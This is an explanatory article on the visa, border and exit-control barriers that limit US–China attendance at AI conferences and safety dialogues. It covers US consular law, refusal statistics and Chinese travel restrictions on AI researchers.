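# Travel restrictions and visa barriers to AI scientific meetings between the United States and China

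## What a cross-bloc AI meeting is and whose permission it needs

A cross-bloc AI meeting is a scientific meeting meant to bring together researchers from China and researchers from the United States and its partners. The two countries produce much of the world's AI research, and their scientists meet at large academic conferences, small closed discussions of AI risk, and government-run summits. Whether a particular person can attend depends on consulates, border officers, employers, funders, and lawyers who check sanctions lists. The requirements vary a good deal with the kind of meeting.

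### Three kinds of meeting

At an open research conference, anyone may submit a paper and, while places last, buy a ticket. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), among the largest, drew roughly 25,000 people to San Diego in 2025, according to *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a Nikkei Asia article reprinted by KrASIA. In 2026 its main site is Sydney (6 to 12 December), with satellites in Atlanta and Paris (9 to 13 December). Each accepted paper in the core tracks guarantees a place for one designated author, while other co-authors and the general public register first come, first served, according to a post on registration by NeurIPS (2026).

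Authors know the dates of such a conference long in advance, but not whether they will have a paper in it. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page lists 24 September as the date authors were told of decisions, a little over ten weeks before the Sydney meeting's opening day. Its *Visa Information 2026* page strongly advises people to apply for an Australian visa at least six to eight weeks before they travel. That leaves two to four weeks of slack, and choosing who would present in which city took up some of it, since authors had until 30 September to state a preference. The timing is worse for workshop authors. NeurIPS warns that if they wait for acceptance before applying, they will very likely have no visa decision by the time the conference starts.

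A safety dialogue is a small, invitation-only meeting where scientists from both blocs discuss the risks of advanced AI. It usually ends with a joint statement. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, focuses on dialogues that include at least American and Chinese institutions, draw mainly on people with a technical background, and leave out official government representatives. Diplomats call this track II, meaning that participants may know people in government but speak for themselves.

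The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which held its fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17 to 19 April 2026. The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao attended, as did Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The group drafted and signed a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) points readers to the list of signatories, but neither it nor Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤*, published on 27 May 2026, records who argued for what.

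Guest and colleagues recommend this sort of discretion, including a Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They are less sure about hiding the guest list. Secrecy lowers the political risk of attending, but it also prevents participants from getting credit for it. One compromise is to announce only some names. They don't think organisers could or should hide attendance from governments, so a secret guest list would not help participants avoid exit controls. Other collaborative work on AI safety is more open. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a shared research agenda, begins with its list of contributors.

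At an intergovernmental summit, the invited government generally chooses whom to send. Because the government wants its delegates to go, they have their employer's consent and permission to leave the country. Scientists who come with the academic contingent still have to get both for themselves. The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, academics and civil society. The United States took part at working level, through a senior adviser from the White House science office. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, so delegations have most of a year's notice.

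Some events, such as the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, combine an industry fair, an academic conference and a high-level political meeting. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* lists the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand among those present, and Xi Jinping as the keynote speaker. An American academic who gives a technical talk there is also attending a Chinese state event.

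### The permissions a traveller needs

A researcher going to an open conference or a safety dialogue may need all seven of the following.

1. The employer has to agree. Some employers and authorities go further and impose travel pre-approval, a standing requirement to get consent before going abroad, sometimes with the passport handed over. Guest and colleagues point out that an institution may keep people at home for fear that they will pass technical know-how to a rival. Such a refusal normally stays inside the organisation unless somebody talks to a reporter.

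2. The traveller's own country has to let the person out. For most Americans that means little more than a valid passport. Chinese authorities can impose an exit ban, a formal decision that border officers enforce, and a new State Council regulation on exit and entry, Order 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. The public usually learns of individual cases from the press, if at all.

3. The host country has to issue an entry visa, which is permission to come to its border and ask to enter. NeurIPS stresses that host governments alone make this decision. For Australia's business visitor visa it tells applicants to supply evidence of earlier foreign travel and of attendance at similar events, which is awkward for a student going to a first conference. Applicants for a US visa need an interview in person, and US law bars some Chinese researchers outright. The consulate gives its answer to the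 applicant and does not announce it.

4. A border officer has to admit the traveller. NeurIPS warns that even people with a US visa may face additional screening on arrival, and suggests they carry the same evidence they took to the interview, with a printed invitation letter. If an officer turns someone back, outsiders hear of it only when the traveller or the employer chooses to say so.

5. Somebody has to pay. The employer, a grant body or the conference itself decides. NeurIPS (2026) offers free registration and prepaid rooms to people in financial need, but no flights, and it ties each in-person award to one city. Funders turn down individuals in private. Occasionally a funder refuses a whole event, and that does become public: in spring 2026 The Wire China reported that Chinese professional bodies had revoked funding for scientists applying to attend NeurIPS.

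6. The organiser has to be legally free to accept the person. An American organiser must check the SDN list, the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, with whom Americans may not do business. The organiser and its lawyers decide how far the law reaches. Both the list and the conference's policy are public, so this is the one barrier that a traveller can check before spending any money.

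7. The traveller has to be able to get back. This weighs most on Chinese citizens who live in the United States, because a trip to Sydney may end with a request to American officials for re-entry. KrASIA reported that the Trump administration had tightened visa issuance and begun revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to China's government. A student who stays home for that reason never applies for anything, and so leaves no refusal for anyone to count.

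A single refusal is enough to prevent the trip, and if it comes late, the presentation may be impossible to rearrange. NeurIPS allows no change of presenter or poster location once it has finalised the allocations. Under that rule, an author who is refused an Australian visa in November cannot give the guaranteed place to a co-author whose passport makes travel easier, or move the poster to Paris.

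### Why meet in person at all

Most AI research crosses borders without travel, because researchers post their papers and code online. A researcher in Beijing can read a result from California the same day. The argument for travel is stronger for safety work, because much of what matters in that field isn't in the papers.

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to include social time to help participants trust each other. Shared activities and informal conversation seem to have helped both at track II meetings and at the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear arms. They add that participants need to learn how little influence some of their counterparts have at home. Otherwise a scientist who makes sensible statements at a meeting can seem dishonest when their employer later does the opposite. People learn this more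 easily over several dinners than in a scheduled call.

Meeting in person also helps people speak candidly, because nobody in a closed room has to wonder who is listening off camera. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts, which may limit what they can say. The topics are also sensitive. The London statement called for testing models before release, early access for vetted defenders, and arrangements between countries for sharing threat indicators, and a useful discussion of any of these soon turns to unfixed flaws and unreleased models.

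Frank discussion also makes employers nervous. Guest and colleagues list leaks of capability insights among the main ways a dialogue could do harm, and they recommend focusing on conceptual questions and setting rules against sharing technical specifics. Franker discussion therefore gives a laboratory more reason to refuse permission. Organisers have to compromise, and an outsider can't tell how frank the resulting discussion is.

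The evidence for all this is weaker than people sometimes suggest. Guest and colleagues say they draw on a few comparable events, handbooks written mainly about violent conflicts, and their own experience. None of these is a controlled comparison of in-person meetings and video calls. Fynn Heide, one of Guest's two co-authors, now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS.

Claims about what these meetings achieve need similar care. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an account of the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements in forming policy. Zhang is well placed to know, but he also co-founded the series. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues more modestly that talks between scientists can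 make the subject less political and spread a common understanding of the science. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Zhang's university, has argued that expert dialogues have already discussed many of the technical questions and that the main obstacle is now political. If that is right, more meetings of scientists will not produce an agreement by themselves, but officials who do negotiate will have less groundwork to do.

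### How much of the field works in China

A conference that Chinese researchers could not reach would lose a large share of its authors. Tsinghua University was the most common author affiliation for papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025, ahead of Google, according to AI World figures cited by KrASIA. The Wire China, drawing on the same project, reported that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* also puts Tsinghua first, with 859 author entries, followed by Peking University with 607 and Google with 550. It lists 12,046 entries for China, about a third more than the 9,058 for the United States.

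Both rankings put Tsinghua first, but they disagree about second place, probably because they count different things. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues at AI World, 2025) counts each distinct affiliation once per paper, so a university with six authors on a paper scores the same as a company with one author. These figures cover machine learning in general and don't measure China's share of safety research, which is a much smaller field.

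Consulates look at a researcher's passport, which may not match the country of their affiliation. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites data from The Economist showing that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 began their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. Many of them now work elsewhere. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, followed 100 Chinese researchers who had papers at the 2019 conference while affiliated with American organisations, and found 87 of them still in the United States in 2025. By affiliation they belong to the American side, but those who have kept Chinese citizenship still face many of the same visa questions as a colleague in Beijing.

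### How far to trust the evidence

Published rules, such as a proclamation, a State Council order or a conference's visa page, are the strongest evidence on travel barriers. They establish what the rule is, but much less about how officials apply it. They can also be wrong. In March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook that linked to a US sanctions database far broader than the law required it to follow, and it reversed itself four days later.

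Press reports based on unnamed sources rank lower as evidence, but they are often the only evidence available because researchers and officials have good reasons to stay anonymous. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair at NeurIPS anonymously told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit in 2026 for fear of looking "politically incorrect" at home. This is decent evidence that the fear exists, but poor evidence of how many papers the conference lost. Such reports deserve more weight when several outlets get the same account from different people, or when a published rule later matches it.

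The worst gap is in visa refusals, which hardly anyone records by conference. At the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Bremen in August 2026, China led the registrations with 669 people, two more than Germany. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report in the Chinese technology press, said that far fewer Chinese participants seemed to be in the halls. Bo An, a vice-chair of the programme committee, told the reporter that this was in large part because strict visa officers at the consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applicants. The programme chair, Diego Calvanese, acknowledged that the national figures covered registrations and that the organisers had not analysed attendance.

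## How the United States decides visas for Chinese researchers

Congress and the State Department publish most of the rules on American visas, so the law is much easier to document than the refusals behind the low attendance in Bremen. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (21 July 2026), a report for members of Congress, covers most of the steps between the consulate and the border. Suppose a doctoral student at a university in Beijing wants to present an accepted paper in person at a conference in California.

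### The form and the interview

A Chinese student attending a conference in the United States needs a B-1 visa, the visitor visa for business. The State Department fact sheet *U.S. Business Visas (B-1) and Allowable Uses* lists scientific conferences and seminars among the permitted activities. People who come for longer to study or do research use F (student) and J (exchange) visas, and much of the policy aimed at Chinese scientists applies only to those visas. Citizens of the 42 countries in the Visa Waiver Program can get an online authorisation instead of a B-1 visa. China is not a member and is far from qualifying, because members must have a visitor visa refusal rate below 3 per cent and China's is much higher.

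For the 2025 meeting in San Diego, NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2025* (2025) warned that incomplete applications had been a common reason for visa denials in earlier years. It told authors to buy a registration, generate an invitation letter, file the visa application, and then return to the letter page to enter the application number.

A consular officer then interviews the applicant and normally decides the case alone, although the Secretary of State can direct an officer to refuse someone on foreign policy or security grounds. The visitor chapter of the State Department's manual, *Tourists and Business Visitors and Mexican Border Crossing Cards* (2026), requires officers to check that the applicant has a home abroad and doesn't intend to abandon it, that the visit has a definite end, and that its only purpose is legitimate business or pleasure. If any of these conditions isn't met, the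 officer must refuse the visa under section 214(b) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, the main US immigration statute.

Under Section 214(b), visa officers presume that a visitor intends to immigrate, and the applicant must persuade them otherwise. Officers may not accept an offer to leave a spouse or child behind as proof. NeurIPS suggests bringing a return booking, proof of funding, evidence of a job or a place on a course, and evidence of family ties at home. A professor with a family can gather these easily. A single student who graduates in the spring has no job to return to, and an officer may see a good reason for the student to look for one in the United States. Section 214(b) is not specific to AI or China, but it is hardest on junior researchers, who often present the papers.

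### Technology checks and administrative processing

An officer who believes that a student will return home may still be concerned about the technology the student could take back. Section 212(a)(3)(A) bars anyone whom an officer has reasonable ground to believe is coming to break US export law, even "incidentally". To help officers identify such cases, the department compiled a list of sensitive fields, the State Department's *Technology Alert List* (2002), which it revised after the attacks of September 2001. A later edition, the State Department's *Technology Alert List* (2010), served as guidance for the same legal ground. The State Department's *9 FAM 40.31 Notes*, a 2012 edition of the manual, also required officers to request a security advisory opinion from the department before deciding most possible cases. These documents explain how a referral on technology grounds works, but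 they are too old to establish which fields trigger one today.

During these checks, the application is in administrative processing, which can continue until after a conference has ended. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department's manual forbids officers to put an application on hold, so an officer who needs more information must refuse it under section 221(g) and continue working on it. The applicant therefore sees "refused" on the application website while the case is still open. The department sets no common deadline, and processing times depend on the applicant's circumstances.

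The State Department's annual table, *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*, shows roughly how common each ground is. The figures below cover all types of temporary visa and applicants of all nationalities in fiscal year 2024.

| Section of the Act | Meaning | Applications found ineligible | Findings overcome that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214(b) | Applicant did not show a right to a temporary visa | 3,010,544 | 11,910 |
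| 221(g) | Application incomplete or needing more checks | 809,735 | 672,461 |
| 212(f) | Presidential proclamation | 1,102 | 48 |
| 212(a)(3)(A)(i) | Espionage, sabotage, technology transfer | 136 | 18 |

Some findings overcome in 2024 date from earlier years, so the last two columns don't describe exactly the same people, but the top two rows still differ clearly. Officers cleared about 83 applications under 221(g) for every 100 new findings, compared with about 0.4 per 100 under 214(b). For most applicants, administrative processing means delay, but a delayed visa can arrive too late for a conference with a fixed date.

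The bottom row is surprisingly small for a concern that dominates the public argument over Chinese scientists. The number has also been falling, from 586 such findings worldwide in the State Department's *Table XIX* for 2020 to 351 in the table for 2022. But technology checks affect more than the hundred or so people a year in that row, because it omits applicants whose cases stay in administrative processing until the conference is over and those whom a suspicious officer refuses under 214(b).

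### Appeals, courts and revocation

A student who gets a final refusal has little recourse, because the State Department has no uniform appeals process beyond review by a supervisor. Applicants may generally apply again, but conference authors don't have time to do so. Members of Congress have twice introduced bills to create a Board of Visa Appeals or allow court review of some denials, but none became law.

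Courts also rarely review visa refusals, under a doctrine called consular nonreviewability. In *Knauff v. Shaughnessy* the Supreme Court held that a foreigner seeking admission has no right to it and that judges may not review an exclusion unless a law authorises them to. A later case, *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, created a narrow exception that lets Americans sue if a visa refusal burdens their own constitutional rights, such as the right to hear a speaker. Conference organisers might sue on this basis, but they would probably lose, because the government only has to give a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" for the refusal. The Supreme Court did not widen the exception in 2024, when it held in *Department of State v. Muñoz* that a citizen has no fundamental liberty interest in a foreign spouse's admission.

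Delay is a little easier to challenge than refusal. An applicant stuck in administrative processing can ask a federal court for a writ of mandamus, an order that the consulate finish deciding. Some judges treat the "refused" label as a final decision and decline to hear the case, but the Congressional Research Service found that most courts that have considered the issue allow such suits. If the applicant wins, the officer must decide but can still refuse the visa. Even a successful suit would probably finish too late for an author who has about ten weeks between a paper's acceptance and the start of the meeting.

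Even after a visa is issued, section 221(i) lets a consular officer or the Secretary of State revoke it at any time, at their discretion. Congress allows a court to review a revocation only if it is the government's sole ground for trying to remove the person from the country, so a student still in Beijing can't get a review.

### Inspection on arrival

The student applies for admission at the airport in California. The officer there works for Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, and may disagree with the consular officer. CBP can revoke the visa on the spot and put the traveller into expedited removal, a fast procedure that sends people home unless they ask for asylum or express a fear of persecution.

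The most prominent recent case of scholars being turned back on the way to a meeting happened in Seattle. According to the Associated Press' *China urges travelers to avoid Seattle airport after 20 scholars were denied* (2026), Chinese officials said in April that US Customs and Border Protection had questioned about 20 Chinese scholars flying in for an academic conference and refused them entry, although all had visas. NTD's *20 Chinese Scholars Denied US Entry at Seattle Airport* (2026) reported that the reason was unclear. *U.S. Visa Vetting Policy Threatens Academic Exchanges* (Qi, 2026), published in May in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, also described the incident and called the questioning malicious.

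The three reports don't independently confirm the incident, because the two American ones are based on a post on X by China's consular service and Qi repeats the Chinese government's account. Neither American report included a reply from CBP, and nobody named the conference or the scholars' field. The reports are good evidence that China's government has a grievance and fair evidence that a group of scholars went home early, but the incident can't be counted as a refusal of AI researchers.

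In November the Chinese consulate in Los Angeles issued a similar warning about Honolulu. Officers there had searched travellers' electronic devices, revoked visas and held people in a federal detention centre before deporting them, according to *Chinese consulate warns Chinese nationals of arbitrary questioning, detention risks at Honolulu* (2026) in Global Times, another Chinese state outlet. The consulate did not say whether any of them were scientists, but the device searches would concern a laboratory deciding whether to let somebody travel with unpublished work on a laptop.

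Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, quoted Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now at a private law firm, on a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China. Some of Fisher's clients had had their homes searched and others had "been stopped at the border". Most of the investigations had not led to charges. Fisher knows these cases well because he represents people in trouble, but he sees little of the researchers who pass through the airport without incident.

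### Proclamation 10043

*Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020), the best-known American restriction on Chinese scientists, suspended the entry of certain Chinese nationals who come on F or J visas to study or do research. It does not apply to visitor visas, so it would not stop the student from Beijing. It also does not apply to the H-1B and O-1 visas that many company researchers hold.

Within the F and J categories, the order covers any Chinese national above undergraduate level who has a tie to an organisation in China that "implements or supports" the country's military-civil fusion strategy. The tie can be current funding, or past or present employment, study or research. The order defines military-civil fusion as action by China, or at its behest, to acquire foreign technology, especially critical and emerging technology, and divert it to the military. It does not name any organisations,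 and the Secretary of State has "sole discretion" to decide who is covered.

Trump's stated reason was that Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property", partly to modernise the People's Liberation Army. By this reasoning, people who are or have been associated with the army are at high risk of exploitation. The operative clause is much broader than this concern, since a civilian university can support military-civil fusion even if its students have no contact with the army.

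Exemptions cover permanent residents, spouses of citizens and permanent residents, members of the US armed forces with their spouses and children, and people whose travel falls under US treaty obligations, including those to the United Nations. Officials can also admit someone to further law enforcement or the national interest. The most important exemption for scientists covers fields that the Secretaries of State and Homeland Security determine would not contribute to military-civil fusion. Medieval history presumably qualifies, but machine learning researchers are unlikely to be able to rely on this exemption because the definition of military-civil fusion emphasizes emerging technology.

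Where a person earned their first degree can be enough for a visa refusal, which may rule out an American doctorate. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US for Small Number of Graduate* reports students saying that officers appeared to be refusing them because of where in China they had been undergraduates. This is consistent with the proclamation's text, which exempts people coming to the United States for undergraduate study but counts past study at a covered institution against everyone else.

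The proclamation has no end date, and the Biden administration kept it. The 2024 table lists 1,102 findings against temporary visas under all presidential proclamations combined, across every nationality, so officers cited this one at most that many times. The count excludes people who never applied because of the rule, and it may exclude applicants whom officers refused on a different ground.

A professor can therefore legally visit for a week on a B-1 visa even if the proclamation bars their university's students. If a consulate refuses a short conference visitor, the proclamation can't be the legal ground. The ground is more likely to be 214(b), an unfinished check under 221(g) or, rarely, a finding on technology transfer. The officer can see the same CV whether or not the proclamation applies, and an affiliation could still make the officer more doubtful about the applicant's plans.

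### The 2025 revocation policy and its aftermath

On 28 May 2025 the State Department, under Secretary of State Marco Rubio, announced that it would "aggressively revoke visas for Chinese students". The revocations concerned students already in the country. The department also promised to revise its criteria to scrutinise all future visa applications from China and Hong Kong more closely, which, read literally, included applications from conference visitors.

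Kang, a law student at New York University, writes in the commentary *Visa Restrictions and the Scrutiny of Chinese Scholars in the United States* that the students at risk were those with connections to the Chinese Communist Party or in "critical fields". Officials didn't say how many students that included. The party criterion is hard to apply narrowly because every Chinese university and research institute has a party committee, and dealing with it is an ordinary part of academic life.

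Trump soon sounded friendlier toward Chinese students. According to headlines collected in Boise State University's *Export Control Links*, he said he had "always been in favor" of them and announced a plan to welcome 600,000, more than twice the roughly 277,000 who were in the country in 2023–24. Kang writes that the administration partially scaled back the revocation plan under pressure from universities, industry and trade negotiators, but kept the heightened scrutiny.

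Visa procedures tightened even as the president took a friendlier line on student numbers. On 18 June 2025 the State Department began requiring applicants for student and exchange visas to set their social media profiles to public. In August the Department of Homeland Security proposed to admit students for a fixed period of at most four years. The existing rule lets them stay as long as they comply with the terms of their status. In December the social media requirement began to apply to H-1B workers. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed these measures and the May 2025 announcement, and recorded no withdrawal of any of them. Proclamation 10043 also remains in place as of late 2026.

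It is hard to tell how many Chinese researchers have lost visas this way. By December 2025 the government had reportedly revoked the visas or ended the status of over 8,000 foreign students, but that figure covers all nationalities and includes cases unrelated to research, such as that of a Turkish graduate student who had co-written an opinion article about Gaza. An official told the Washington Examiner that the most common reasons for revoking temporary visas were assault, theft and drink-driving (*Trump’s State Department has revoked over 80,000 nonimmigrant visas since January*, 2025). These totals show the administration's readiness to revoke visas but provide very little information about technology transfer.

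### Refusal rates and student visas

Conference travellers use visitor visas, which consulates refused to 20.21 per cent of Chinese applicants in fiscal year 2025, according to the State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate* table. The rate was down about five percentage points from 25.37 per cent the year before, according to State Department figures, even though fiscal year 2025 included the first eight months of Trump's second term. It was still much higher than in 2013, when the State Department recorded 8.5 per cent for mainland China.

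A refusal rate can fall because officers have become more lenient or because people with weak cases have stopped applying. Business and tourist visas for all nationalities fell by about 3.4 per cent in the first eight months of 2025, the Daily Herald reported, while staff cuts reduced the number of interview appointments. Cecilia Esterline, an immigration analyst at the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, told the paper that nobody could separate the effect of lower demand from that of policy. The same problem applies to the Chinese refusal rate, and most of the applicants it covers are probably tourists and business travellers.

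Student visas fell much more steeply. According to Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026), the United States issued over a third fewer F-1 visas to Chinese applicants in the summer of 2025 than in the summer of 2024, and nearly two-thirds fewer to Indians. The decline matters for who will be working in American laboratories in five years. People often cite these figures when discussing scientific exchange, but the figures do not measure conference refusals. F-1 visas have different rules from the visas used to attend conferences, and the number issued can fall because fewer people apply as well as because officers refuse more applicants.

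No published figure shows how many AI researchers are refused visas for scientific meetings. The State Department breaks refusals down by nationality or by legal ground, but not by the traveller's profession or the event they hoped to attend. An AI researcher refused a visa for a safety dialogue is counted among three million refusals under 214(b). Organisers could collect better data, since they issue the invitation letters and hear from people seeking refunds. NeurIPS, which opened a second site in Mexico City in 2025, already collects visa application numbers from its authors and allows cancellations after a denial. A yearly count of letters issued and visas denied, by country, would be more informative on this question than the government's published data.

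### Leaving the United States and getting back in

Chinese researchers who live in the United States may need a new visa to return from a meeting abroad, because their visa can expire while they are in the country. A visa is needed only for entry. A student's right to stay depends on immigration status, which lasts as long as the student follows the rules, so an expired visa does not make the student's presence unlawful.

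Revocation works in a similar way. According to the Congressional Research Service, if the State Department revokes a student's visa, the student's status generally doesn't end automatically, though the government may start removal proceedings. A student who then leaves the country will probably need a new visa to return, and has to apply for it abroad. A four-day conference trip would then require the whole procedure described above, from interview to inspection, while the student's home, job and unfinished experiments are in the United States.

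Proclamation 10043 makes this worse for people on F and J visas. Because it suspends entry, a doctoral student who has spent years in an American laboratory can be refused re-entry after a week abroad. According to guidance by the University of Massachusetts (2020, updated in 2024), the ban applies to people seeking entry as well as to visa applicants. Permanent residents are exempt. The proclamation does not cover people on work visas, but they still need a valid visa to return, and uncertainty about policy affects them too. In an article reprinted by KrASIA, a doctoral student at the University of Texas said that people on O-1 visas, for extraordinary ability, "should be OK", but was unsure what Trump would do.

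People might stay at home even if most of those who travel return without trouble, because the possible loss is so large. A researcher in Beijing who is refused a visa misses one conference, while a researcher based in Austin who is refused one while abroad may lose a doctorate or a job. The benefit of the trip is a poster session, so for many people in the second position, declining the invitation is sensible even at fairly low odds of refusal.

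Nobody knows how many Chinese AI researchers in the United States skip meetings because of visa concerns. The rules create a real risk, and interviews show that people worry about visas, but no published survey has asked these researchers which meetings they skipped and why. Judging by Matt Sheehan's sample, the group is large enough for the answer to matter.

Some people may now hesitate to take even domestic flights. *Chinese neuroscientist at Princeton is held by ICE after detention at Washington* (Tang, 2026) describes the case of Eva Yi Xie, a doctoral student whom immigration officers detained on 19 November as she tried to fly home to New Jersey from a conference in Washington. The government says Xie overstayed a temporary visa in 2016. Her lawyer says she came at 14 with her family and has permission to live and study in the country while her asylum claim is pending. The case concerns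 a neuroscience student's disputed immigration status, and no consulate had refused her a visa. It shows only that a conference trip can bring someone with a contested status into contact with immigration officers, who have been detaining more people at airports since the summer.

### The argument over screening

The security case starts from how China organises research. Several universities do both civilian and defence work, and the policy of military-civil fusion aims to move results from one to the other. An American officer can't tell from a CV where a project will end up. According to Kang, supporters of tighter screening argue that Beijing uses open research environments to get around export controls. In 2020 prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers, including a graduate student of AI at Indiana University, with lying about military ties on their visa applications, according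 to The Scientist's *Foreign Researchers Accused of Hiding Links to Chinese Military*.

Many of the prosecutions from that period failed. In 2021 the Justice Department dismissed visa fraud charges against five Chinese researchers after an FBI analysis raised doubts about whether the question on the form was clear. About a quarter of defendants were convicted under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Defenders of screening can fairly reply that failing to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt doesn't show that an applicant had no ties to the military, and that visa officers deliberately work to a lower standard because refusing someone entry is much less severe than imprisoning them. But there is almost no way to appeal a refusal, so an officer's mistakes usually go uncorrected.

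Critics complain just as much that decisions are unpredictable. AAU, an association of American research universities, joined 40 other groups in asking the State Department for a briefing on Proclamation 10043, citing reports that officers were applying it very broadly and delaying critical projects. Kang finds no "clear or predictable pattern" in the decisions. AILA, the association of American immigration lawyers, argued in 2026 that revocations and added vetting were turning international students away. The obvious remedy is to publish the list of covered institutions and a deadline for finishing the checks. Officials can answer that applicants would use a public list to decide what to leave off their CVs. That worry is reasonable for recent jobs, which are easy to omit, but weaker for degrees, which officers can ask applicants to document. It is also not a reason to avoid setting a deadline.

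Refusing visas to Chinese researchers can also deprive the United States of their work. Sheehan puts their share of American AI research at between a quarter and a third. Sheehan concedes that nobody knows how many of them engage in economic espionage, but finds it hard to imagine that losses from any theft could match that contribution. This is a strong argument for admitting people who will live and work in the country, but a much weaker one for admitting visitors who come for a week and take their expertise home.

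The case for admitting that visitor has to be that a refusal protects little. Attending a large academic meeting in person gives the visitor conversation, mostly about work that is already public or soon will be, so security screening achieves little there. People speak more frankly at a closed safety dialogue, and an American official could reasonably want to know who is in the room. But the organisers know every participant by name months ahead, and a consulate could check twenty named scientists before the meeting if it started early enough. The B-1 procedure has no separate track for such checks. The manual allows officers to expedite urgent business travel, but otherwise a senior scientist travelling to a safety dialogue waits in the same queue as tourists.

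## How China limits foreign travel by its AI specialists

Most Chinese citizens need only a passport to leave the country. Prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms have faced limits on foreign travel for years, and since early 2025 journalists have reported similar limits on people who build AI at private companies. The government has published almost nothing about these newer limits, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from unnamed sources. It has published Order 841, which contains an exit ban that could apply to AI engineers, but it has not published any requirement to get approval before traveling, as described in the press.

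### Advice, approval and exit bans

News reports tend to call any of these limits a travel ban, but the differences matter to anyone trying to bring a Chinese scientist to a meeting. The type of limit determines who made the decision and whether anyone can change it.

| Measure | Who imposes it | On whom | How it works | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not to travel | National or local officials | Leading AI founders, executives and researchers | Official pressure, with reports before and after any trip | No formal decision to appeal against |
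| Pre-approval | Government agencies or an employer | People whose work officials consider strategic, and some of their families | The person must ask before each trip; the penalty for not asking is unclear | No known procedure |
| Passport custody | Usually the employer | Senior staff of state firms; key staff at the AI company DeepSeek | The person has no document to travel on | Up to the employer |
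| Exit ban | An authority with legal power to do so | People who fall under a ground in law | Officers stop the person at the border | The authority must normally explain the remedies in writing |

In a commentary on Order 841, Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain the legal difference between the last two rows. An employer's decision to withhold approval or keep a passport is generally an internal matter. Border officers can stop somebody only after a competent authority has formally imposed a restriction and notified them. The two systems are separate, so an employer's consent doesn't prevent another authority from imposing an exit ban. Song and Guan are writing about public officials, but the same reasoning applies to a private company, which has even less authority to act for the border police.

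An engineer whose employer holds their passport cannot travel abroad, whether or not border officers would have let them leave. The distinction between an employer's refusal and a government exit ban is more useful to meeting organisers. An employer can reconsider after a phone call or a change to the agenda, but the organiser of a small meeting is unlikely to persuade a ministry to lift an exit ban.

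### The advice against visiting the United States

The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 28 February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to stay away from the United States. Timsina (2025), summarizing the report for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, wrote that officials were also discouraging executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting American allies unless absolutely necessary. The White House and China's State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

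GZERO Media (2025) described warnings against foreign travel from officials in technology hubs including Beijing and Shanghai, but no official ban. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. The duty to report afterwards is a problem for safety dialogues held under the Chatham House rule, because participants with that duty can't safely promise to keep the other speakers' identities private, and the other speakers may suspect this.

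Timsina relayed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris that February, and that the founder of another large AI start-up had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. The second case is better evidence of government restrictions, because Timsina gave no reason for Liang's decision. It also suggests that officials were intervening in individual trips well before anyone reported a general policy.

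### Passports at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. Citing three people familiar with the company, Osawa and Liu reported in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* that executives had recently forbidden some research and development staff to travel abroad freely. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* added, from the same report, that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave China without approval.

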